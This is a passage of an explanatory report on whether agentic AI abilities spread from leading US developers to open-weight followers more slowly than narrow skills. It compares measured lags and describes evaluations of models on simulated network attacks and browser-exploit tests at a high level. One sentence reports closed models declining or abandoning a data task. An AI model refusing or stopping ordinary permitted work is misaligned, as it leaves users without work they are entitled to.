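# Whether agentic AI capabilities spread more slowly than narrow skills

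## The claim and the terms it uses

Some researchers and analysts hold that the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) models to carry out long tasks with software tools spreads from the leading developers to their rivals more slowly than the ability to answer short, self-contained questions. They argue that long tasks depend on engineering knowledge that the leaders do not publish and that outsiders find hard to work out alone. Whether they are right matters to governments, because the length of a lead affects how much time governments could gain from export controls or better security around a model.

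### Models, training and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text should come next. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers learned in training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights, and closed if customers can reach it only through the developer's own service.

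Training has two main stages. In the first, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and each error slightly adjusts its weights. The model gets most of its command of language and general knowledge from this stage. In the second, developers shape how the model uses that knowledge, partly by showing it good answers and increasingly through trial and error, called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

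Grading a sum only requires comparing the answer with the correct one, but a model learning to book a table or repair a program needs somewhere to practise. Developers therefore build or buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces or tasks with automatic grading. The research firm SemiAnalysis described suppliers that hire programmers to copy the look of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, then sell the copies to AI developers for their models to practise navigating. It counted more than 35 companies selling training environments.

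A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that turns that text into action. It passes the model's commands to a browser or a command line, feeds back the results, stores notes, and repeats this until the task is finished. Harnesses matter a good deal. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of agent tests but did not give users a better experience. The paper attributes this to Anthropic having worked longer on its harness.

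The leaders are US developers, which have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to an ability index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. "Frontier" here means the highest level of ability that any model has shown publicly at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the leaders' internal systems are more capable than their public ones, so the frontier can be lower than the level the leaders have actually reached.

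The closest followers mostly release open weights, and most are Chinese: Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among publicly available models on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models at about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models at about six months behind.

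Those figures are lags, meaning the time between the first leading model reaching some level of ability and the first following model reaching it. Raschka's lags are backward-looking, so they measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

### Where a narrow skill ends

In this report, a narrow skill is an ability that short, self-contained problems can test, such as science questions or competition maths. Agentic ability is the ability to plan and carry out a long task of many dependent steps with tools, while noticing and repairing errors. Junyang Lin, who used to lead Alibaba's Qwen models, makes much the same distinction in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. He describes agentic thinking as "thinking in order to act", with plans that change as results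 come in. Exam-style tests miss most of this ability. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) notes that a single-exchange test cannot measure whether a model recovers from an error or stays coherent over a long interaction.

The line between narrow skills and agentic capabilities is clear at the extremes and blurry in between. A competition programming problem is narrow, even if it is very hard, because the problem statement contains everything the solver needs and a judging program accepts or rejects the result.

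A single software fix is harder to classify. The best-known test of this kind, SWE-bench, takes real faults from public software projects, so the model has to search unfamiliar files, edit them and run checks, which is tool use with dependent steps. But there are not many steps, since a typical solution changes 7 to 10 lines, compared with a median of 181 in a test that the software company Cursor drew from its engineers' working sessions, according to *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*. Cursor's prompts are also shorter and vaguer. Both tests are called agentic coding, but a model could do well on the first and struggle with the second.

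"The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses in its testing, is a plainly agentic task. It has 32 steps across some 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Even so, the score reflects both narrow skill and agentic ability. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for that particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

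Research-level mathematics can test either narrow or agentic skill, so whether it counts for or against the claim depends on how the tester sets the problem. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, tests narrow skill because each problem is a short statement with a checkable answer, even if a specialist might need days to solve it. Mathematics becomes agentic when a model gets an open problem, a library and a week in which to run computations and abandon bad ideas. The FrontierMath results count against the claim. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* judged Kimi K3's coding comparable to that of the leading American models, but found that Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath.

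### Length, tools and novelty

"Agentic" combines at least three properties of a task: how long it is, whether it needs tools, and how much of the method the model has to work out itself. A few recent experiments come close to varying these properties one at a time.

*Staying on Task* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on data-handling exercises of increasing size and found that accuracy fell as the input grew, even though no tools were involved. At the greatest length, the models did worse when the rows were in order but unnumbered than when the rows were shuffled but kept their numbers, which suggests that the models were losing their place. The experiment cannot show whether leading models lose less accuracy, because the researchers excluded the closed models for too often declining the task or stopping early.

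Developers behind the frontier seem to have no great difficulty with tool use when tasks are short. *AgentFloor* (2026) arranged 30 tasks in six tiers, from following an instruction to long planning under fixed constraints. Overall, the best open-weight model matched OpenAI's GPT-5. The gap appeared mainly in the long planning tasks, where neither side was very reliable. GPT-5 was about nine months old by then, so the open-weight model had matched an earlier frontier.

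The third property separated leaders from followers most sharply. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models in the same harness on 56 brain-imaging tasks, with and without a written protocol for the analysis. Without the protocol, scores fell by an average of 0.09 for the closed models and 0.38 for the open-weight models, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The gap between the best closed and the best open-weight score roughly doubled, from 0.149 to 0.291. This fits the idea that followers do well only where someone has written the method down. But the researchers ran the open-weight models on their own machines, and the best of these had 27 and 122 billion weights, a small fraction of Kimi K3's, so size alone might explain much of the difference.

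So a long lag on an "agentic" test may reflect length, or unfamiliar methods, or plain subject knowledge. Composite scores make the problem worse. Agent tasks and short coding problems together make up 58% of the widely quoted Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

### Three meanings of "spread"

People who write about the spread, or diffusion, of AI may have any of three events in mind:

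- **Another developer can build the ability.** Pilz, Heim and Brown use this sense in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). In their model the developer with the most computing power reaches a new capability first, and others follow as training becomes more efficient and the price of entry drops.
- **Anyone can download it.** This takes only one developer able to build the ability and willing to publish the weights.
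- **Organisations use it in their work.** Economists usually mean this. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that know-how about applying AI is often tied to one firm's customers and routines, so that even skilled staff may struggle to carry it to a new employer.

The claim is about how quickly models with these capabilities can be built or downloaded more widely. It doesn't cover their use in organisations, which faces its own obstacles and can lag years behind the release of a model that is free to all.

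Being able to download a model is also different from being able to build one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Someone who downloads such a model gets its capabilities but not the knowledge needed to build it or its successor. Having the capabilities may be enough for misuse, but it mostly isn't enough to compete with other developers.

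### The argument in three premises

The case for slow spread goes like this:

1. Know-how that is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down in full, or cannot, spreads slowly, because it passes through people and practice.
2. Agentic abilities depend on such know-how more than narrow skills do.
3. Followers have no cheaper way to get the same ability.

Therefore followers will take longer to match the leaders in agentic ability than in narrow skills.

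Cases where outsiders quickly rebuild something difficult from little public information would count against the first premise. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites one, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But AlphaFold 2 is a narrow system, so the example leaves open whether agents are different.

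The claim depends mostly on the second premise, whose best-known advocate is Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he argues that complex training environments are much easier to hide than earlier ingredients were, and expects "large gaps in performance" as the leaders move into longer and more specialised work. Lin's essay supports this premise too. According to TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失*, a Chinese news report on the essay, Lin thinks that the edge in reasoning models came from better learning algorithms and feedback, and that in agents it will come from well-designed environments, close integration of training with the systems that run the model, and harness engineering. These last three are the hardest parts of the work to learn from a published paper.

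On the other side, Brown (2025), in *Training Agentic Reasoners*, argues that reasoning models and tool-using agents rest on the same reinforcement-learning foundations. If so, a team that has mastered one already has much of what it needs to build the other. The premise would also be weaker if followers were closer to the frontier in agentic work than on hard narrow problems, and at least one developer reports that pattern. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open-weight model that approaches the closed leaders on agentic tasks but falls much further behind them on CritPt, a test of research-level physics.

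Supporters of the claim disagree about which agents it covers. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, makes an exception for coding, where public code and easy automatic checks should keep open models close. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* uses coding agents as its main example of a large American lead that is not closing, partly because serious users keep supplying failures to learn from. Lambert's version is more careful and narrower than the general claim. Lambert expects the long lags in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the training material is private.

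The third premise fails if followers can buy, copy or download what they cannot work out themselves. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho thinks distillation helps a good deal but that followers still have to do their own trial-and-error training. Followers can also buy environments. The leading American developers pay heavily for new ones, and followers buy them later at a steep discount, according to Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. Cloutier and colleagues, the firmest opponents of the claim, expect rivals to reverse-engineer each advance eventually.

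Comparing lags on the two kinds of ability tests the conclusion directly, but early results conflict. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models caught up faster in the agentic period than in either of the two earlier periods. That finding compares different years, so it could mean only that followers have become quicker at everything. AISI measured a somewhat longer lag on its simulated networks than on its narrow security tasks, but called the network result the weaker evidence.

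A longer lag for agents would not establish the premises either. Ho's own explanation for who keeps up is computing power, and the leaders have about ten times as much of it as many of their rivals. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* suggests that followers wait for exclusive supply deals to expire and then need time to buy and train. Either could delay agents more than narrow skills, even if tacit knowledge played no part.

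## How a lead is measured in months

Any lag in months is an estimate, and two reasonable methods can produce estimates for the same model that differ by several months. A difference in lag between agentic capabilities and narrow skills could easily be smaller than that, so the choice of method matters.

### Timing the first model past each score

The most direct method measures the lag separately at each score on a test. A 2026 study used it to compare open-weight models with closed ones on 17 tests:

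1. Mark thresholds on a test, usually at every 5%.
2. For each threshold, find the first closed model to reach it. That model's release date starts a clock.
3. Find the first open-weight model to reach the same threshold. Its release date stops the clock.
4. Record the time between the two dates as one measurement of the lag.

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed several of the same thresholds as o1-preview on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months. Raschka also finds a 130-day lag for R1, using a composite index.

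Testers rarely try every model, so the first recorded model to pass a threshold may not be the first that could have. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge where an untested model would probably have changed the result, with a few of its judgments overruled, and dropped the doubtful thresholds. It also counted each pair of models only once per test, so that a model passing five thresholds at once did not count five times. This left about 110 measurements. One bias remained, because the first model past a threshold has often had a lucky run. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass a threshold early by luck and make the measured lead start too soon.

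Some lags have not ended, because no open-weight model has reached the score yet. The study left these out and dated each finished lag to when the open-weight model reached the score. If it had used the leading model's release date instead, the figures for recent months would have included only the lags that ended quickly, and the lead would have seemed to shrink.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used for the follower. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Raschka counts to the release of the weights, which puts the model 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Counting to the service launch would give 52 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to about three months, because a backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases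 something better.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Single tests wear out quickly as models approach full marks, so researchers who want a longer record combine many of them. The usual tool is item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

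$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here *P* is a model's expected score on a test, as a fraction of full marks, or its chance of success on a single question. *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4 on its scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If a model improves from 140 to 150 on Epoch's scale, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

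To build the index, Epoch AI collects a table of models' test scores and searches for the model abilities, test difficulties and test slopes that best reproduce it. The table can have gaps as long as enough models share enough tests. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The same lead in index points can convert to different numbers of months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January 2026 by an average of 8 points, or four months. It also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, a rate at which gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps and has recently risen faster than its long-run average.

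An index like this also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, accept that this is untrue but defend it as the simplest place to start. Their own results show where the assumption fails. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench's software repair tasks, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

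Using a single score is a serious limitation here, because a model that is level with the leaders on exams but far behind them on agent tasks scores somewhere in between. Testing whether agentic capabilities spread more slowly than narrow skills requires separate scales. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has one scale for overall ability and another for cybersecurity. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it matched a model about six months old overall and one about four months old in cybersecurity.

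### Looking back and looking forward

Kimi K3 shows how much backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* put Kimi K3's provisional ECI score at 155.5, between the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had released those models 161 and 133 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so the backward-looking lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Comparing fitted trend lines instead gave a lag of 6.1 months.

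The choice of index made a bigger difference. On the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the same article found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Raschka used the firm's separate Progress Index, counted the days until the weights were released, and got 95.

For the forward-looking lag, the article asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the index, which the article converted to about 161 on Epoch AI's. It then extended the trends of the Chinese developers:

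| Trend extended | Central estimate, months after launch | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.ai | 8.8 | 6.6 to 12.5 |
| Best Chinese model from any developer | 11.0 | 8.7 to 14.4 |

The article's headline forecast of 6.6 to 12.5 months is the range for Z.ai alone. All three central estimates are well above the backward-looking lag. The forecast and backward-looking lags would be equal if leaders and followers improved at the same steady rate, but Mythos Preview was a large jump, and Anthropic had been gaining 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot.

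Moonshot seems to have matched Mythos Preview sooner than the central forecast. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the Progress Index, whereas the forecast used the ECI. Claude Fable 5 has an ECI score of 160, almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 and matched its successor, Fable 5.1. If the two indices rank these models alike, Moonshot reached the level of Mythos Preview by 23 October, 6.5 months after that model's launch, and anyone could download a model of that level after 6.9 months. That is at the bottom of the forecast range for Z.ai and slightly below the range for Moonshot. However, Kimi K3 had already done better on the Progress Index than on the ECI, so the date might be later if measured by the ECI.

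The frontier had advanced by then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about 13 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI has changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

### From scores to log-odds

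Raw percentages are a poor guide to the size of a gap between two models. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, correct for this. In the item response formula, log-odds equal *α*(*C* − *D*), where *α* is the slope, *C* is the model's ability and *D* is the test's difficulty. When two models take the same test, *D* cancels out, so the gap between their log-odds is *α* times the difference in their abilities.

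CAISI's July 2026 scores for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 make a convenient example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%. Its odds were 0.914 / 0.086, or 10.6, and the logarithm of that is 2.36. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%, which gives odds of 21.2 and log-odds of 3.06. The gap is 0.7, meaning that GPT-5.5 had about twice the odds of a right answer. The same sum for other tests in CAISI's table gives:

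| Test | Task | Public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | Yes | 74.5 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 95.5 | 0.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | Yes | 75.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| ExploitBench | Attacks on known browser flaws | Yes | 21.4 | 40.7 | 0.9 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Security puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 70.5 | 1.3 |
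| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 78.0 | 1.6 |

SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench are both agentic software tests, but the gap on PortBench is almost five times as large as on SWE-Bench Verified, where it is no bigger than on the science tests. So whether a test is public may matter more than whether it is agentic. Based on standard tests, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

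Task length could also explain some of the difference in the table between PortBench, which requires a whole working program, and SWE-Bench Verified, which requires only small repairs. The two security tests show large gaps even though they are public. Z.ai published no security scores for GLM-5.2, so it may have had little reason to train for those tests. If so, the size of the gap depends on whether developers compete on a test, and a test being public is only a rough sign that they do.

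These gaps are illustrative. They cannot be read directly as months, or compared exactly with one another, because each test has its own slope. With Epoch AI's slopes, a 10-point difference in ability would produce a gap of 0.8 on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI. Converting a gap to months would require the test's slope and the speed at which the frontier was improving on that test. Sampling error is also large. CAISI's margins imply a standard error of about 0.4 on the GPQA gap of 0.7. On the two software tests, CAISI reports the share of automatic checks that the code passed, which is not quite the same as the chance of completing a task.

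### What distorts a comparison

The log-odds of a perfect score are infinite, so anyone using them has to substitute a slightly lower score, and that choice can greatly change the gap between two models. On OTIS-AIME 2025, a 30-problem maths test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 98.6% and GPT-5.5 100%. Epoch AI counts anything above 99.9% as 99.9%, which would make the gap in log-odds 2.7. A limit of 99% would make it 0.3. Tim H (2026) criticises Epoch's index on this point in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

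A test can also hide a real lead when scores are close to the maximum. All five models in CAISI's table scored between 90% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, and GLM-5.2 finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Scores this high leave little room to show how much better the leaders have become at science. If the exams are too easy to separate the top models but the agent tests are not, followers will seem to have caught up only on the exams, which could create false support for the claim that agentic capabilities spread more slowly than narrow skills.

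*A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose questions vary widely in difficulty covers more levels of ability but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

The study of 17 tests found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The gap on both sets was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. The authors suspect that open-weight developers either fail to remove all the test questions from their training data or tune their models to the tests.

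Private tests have their own biases, though. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and the ARC-AGI questions pass through the closed developers' services whenever someone tests their models. Either could raise the leaders' scores and make the gap on private tests look longer than it is.

In the study, reasoning tests had the longest lag of any type, but all three of them were private, so the longer lag may be due to secrecy rather than to the skill being tested. A fair comparison of agentic and narrow skills would use either all private tests or all public ones.

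Many published scores come from developers, who each use their own harness and settings. CAISI ran its agent tests with a standard harness and a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because the instructions, harness and budget differ. Instructions alone can affect results. Scores on the maths tests were 5 to 10% lower without a custom prompt from Z.ai.

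An equal budget also favors some models over others. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model used 150 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. A tight limit would lower the scores of wordy models most, while a generous one would hide the extra computing they use. The effect should be greatest on long tasks, where models are most likely to reach the limit.

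Testers with private questions often send them to an outside company that runs the open weights and promises to keep no data, rather than to a Chinese developer's own service. Faults in that company's set-up can lower the scores without being noticed. This would lengthen the measured lag mainly on private tests, so it may explain part of the gap between the lag estimates of 8 to 10 months and 4 to 6 months.

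CAISI avoided the problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It used a compressed version, apparently the one Z.ai serves to customers, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so refusals would not lower their scores. Ordinary customers cannot do that, so the American models' scores in the table may be higher than the public could get.

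**Models held back from release.** Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. Measuring from that date would lengthen Moonshot's apparent catch-up time from 6.5 months to about 8. Followers also have a delay between finishing a model and releasing it, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that American developers spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month to the true gap.

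## Measured lags for narrow skills and for agents

If agentic ability spreads more slowly than narrow skills, a follower model should trail the leading models by more time on long tasks than on short ones. The fairest check is to give one follower both kinds of test at the same time, so that its developer's staff, budget and release date are the same for both.

Few published results allow that check, and their findings conflict. In AISI's security tests, the lag was about two months longer for agents than for narrow skills, which supports the claim. In Kimi K3's coding and mathematics results, the lag was shorter for agents by five months or more, which is evidence against it. A comparison of eras by Cloutier and colleagues is also evidence against the claim, although it covers different models in different years. The table gives each lag in months between release dates.

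| Comparison | Narrow skill | Agentic ability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, short and long security tasks | 4.3 | 6.7 | Agents 2.4 months slower |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, short and long security tasks | 5.0 | More than 6.8 | Agents at least 1.8 months slower |
| Kimi K3, FrontierMath and coding agents | More than 7.1 | Less than 1.6 | Agents at least 5 months faster |
| Reasoning era and agentic era | 8.5 | 4.8 to 6.0 | Agents 2.5 to 3.7 months faster |

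### Short and long attacks

AISI's study, published in July 2026, is the cleanest of these comparisons because its narrow and agentic tests cover the same subject. The narrow tests were 70 tasks, each focused on a particular security skill such as web exploitation or cryptography. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it, in February 2026. This was true at all four difficulty levels, though the hardest had only eight tasks.

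To test agentic capabilities, AISI ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the leaders in security. AISI says its other simulated networks gave broadly similar results.

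Falling somewhat short of Opus 4.6 was enough to add 2.4 months to GLM-5.2's lag, because 73 days separated Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The difference for DeepSeek is even less certain. AISI matched V4-Pro to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, read the same results as placing it somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was 8.5 months older than V4-Pro, so on Clark's reading the narrow lag could be as long as the agentic one.

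AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also did little to tune its set-up to the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The token limit also doesn't account for price. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model would therefore cost as much as one with Opus 4.5. The lag might be shorter if it were measured by what each model can achieve on a given budget.

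Kimi K3 shows how quickly a result on one network can change. Moonshot announced it a month after GLM-5.2 came out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. One of Kimi K3's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other nine averaged about 15. A two-month difference in lag is not a firm finding when two followers a month apart can differ by six steps and one good run can raise an average by almost two.

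There is also the question of what the followers lack. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled for want of security skill or of staying power. The security company Irregular was more definite about Kimi K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests:

- **Bounded technical tasks.** Kimi K3 did well, often by adapting published attack techniques to an unfamiliar set-up.
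- **Multi-stage attack scenarios.** It was the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve one. GLM-5.2 had solved none.
- **Open-ended research on real software.** It made progress but produced no verified result.

Irregular concluded that the strongest closed models have a smaller lead in basic security knowledge than in keeping a long operation coherent, adapting to setbacks and turning partial progress into a finished result. That would explain why agentic capabilities spread more slowly than narrow skills, but the lag itself was ordinary. No publicly tested model had solved any of the multi-stage scenarios by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026, so Kimi K3 was roughly four to six months behind.

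The joint AISI and CAISI assessment suggests that Kimi K3 was also short of technical skill. In ExploitBench, the model starts with a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gets credit for each step towards a working attack. It does not have to navigate a network. Kimi K3 reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. The tasks can still take hundreds of exchanges with the software, so they do not completely isolate technical skill.

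### Coding, mathematics and pictures

Outside security, the best evidence points the other way. Moonshot published 35 test scores with Kimi K3. By the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three rivals had come out in the 49 days before Kimi K3. Tests by others also put it near the top in coding, where it led a ranking for building web pages and tied with Fable 5 for first in writing efficient code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released 217 days before Kimi K3 came out.

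Kimi K3 was less than two months behind in agentic coding and more than seven months behind in hard, self-contained mathematics, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agentic capabilities spread more slowly than narrow skills.

The choice of tests partly explains this. Twenty of Moonshot's 35 tests covered coding or other agentic work, and none covered security or advanced mathematics. If Moonshot put most of its effort into coding agents, it could have caught up there quickly even if agents are harder to build. Kimi K3 is therefore good evidence against the conclusion that agentic capabilities spread more slowly, but much weaker evidence against the premise that they depend more on tacit knowledge.

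Followers also seem close on longer software work. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, which tests models on difficult software engineering projects. This fits Lambert's view that coding is an exception.

The lag was long on one visual test of a narrow skill. Epoch AI asked models to reason about 60 photos taken during the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture, a task that requires the models to use no tools and make no long plan. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September 2026 open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones, as far behind as GLM-5.2 was on AISI's network. But the test is small, and closed models had improved from 28% to 80% in only ten months.

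CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are harder to classify. They put the model four months behind on security and six months behind overall. At first sight, this counts against the claim that agentic capabilities spread more slowly, because the security tests all require hands-on work, while the overall scale also includes exams.

However, the exams are unlikely to have caused the longer overall lag, because GLM-5.2 was nearly level with the newest US models in science and mathematics. PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting whole programs, is a more likely cause, because GLM-5.2 did much worse on it than the four-month-old Opus 4.6. If so, CAISI's results favour the claim that agentic capabilities spread more slowly than narrow skills, although some of the PortBench gap may be due to the test being private.

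### Comparing the reasoning and agentic eras

Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and chose different tests for each. The tests for the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of obscure expert questions. The four tests for the agentic era, which they date from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, covered software engineering, web research and office work.

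They rescaled the scores so that the best result in each era was 100, averaged the tests with equal weight, and timed how long open-weight models took to match the first leaders:

- DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months.
- Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.
- GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

Cloutier and colleagues measured the lag for reasoning only in 2024 and 2025, and for agents only in 2025 and 2026. Because the kind of skill and the date changed together, two opposite explanations fit their figures equally well.

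Whether agents spread more slowly than reasoning depends on whether followers have become faster at everything. If they have, and the lag halves with each era, as the article summarizes the trend, then the lag on reasoning tests would have fallen from 8.5 months to about 4.3 by 2026. Agents, at 4.8 to 6 months, would be slightly slower to spread. If followers have not become faster in general, the reasoning lag would still be 8.5 months, and agents would spread 2.5 to 3.7 months faster.

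Distinguishing between the two explanations requires lags for several skills over the same years. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, calculated them for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed just under five months, which suggests that followers had not become faster in general. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others rose moderately. This supports the explanation that followers became faster at coding in particular, which weakens the claim that agentic capabilities spread more slowly than narrow skills. But Artificial Analysis's coding tests include short problems, so the fall in coding is only partly about agents.

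The 8.5-month lag for reasoning is also uncertain. Raschka estimates that the original R1 was only 130 days behind the leaders when it came out, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that open-weight models had still not caught up with o1 on WeirdML's machine-learning problems after 11 months. If Cloutier and colleagues had used a shorter estimate like Raschka's, their comparison would have shown little or no advantage for agents.

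CAISI's earlier tests show no clear divide between agents and narrow skills. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. The gains were especially small in security, which is largely hands-on, and in mathematical reasoning, which is a narrow skill.

### The latest figures

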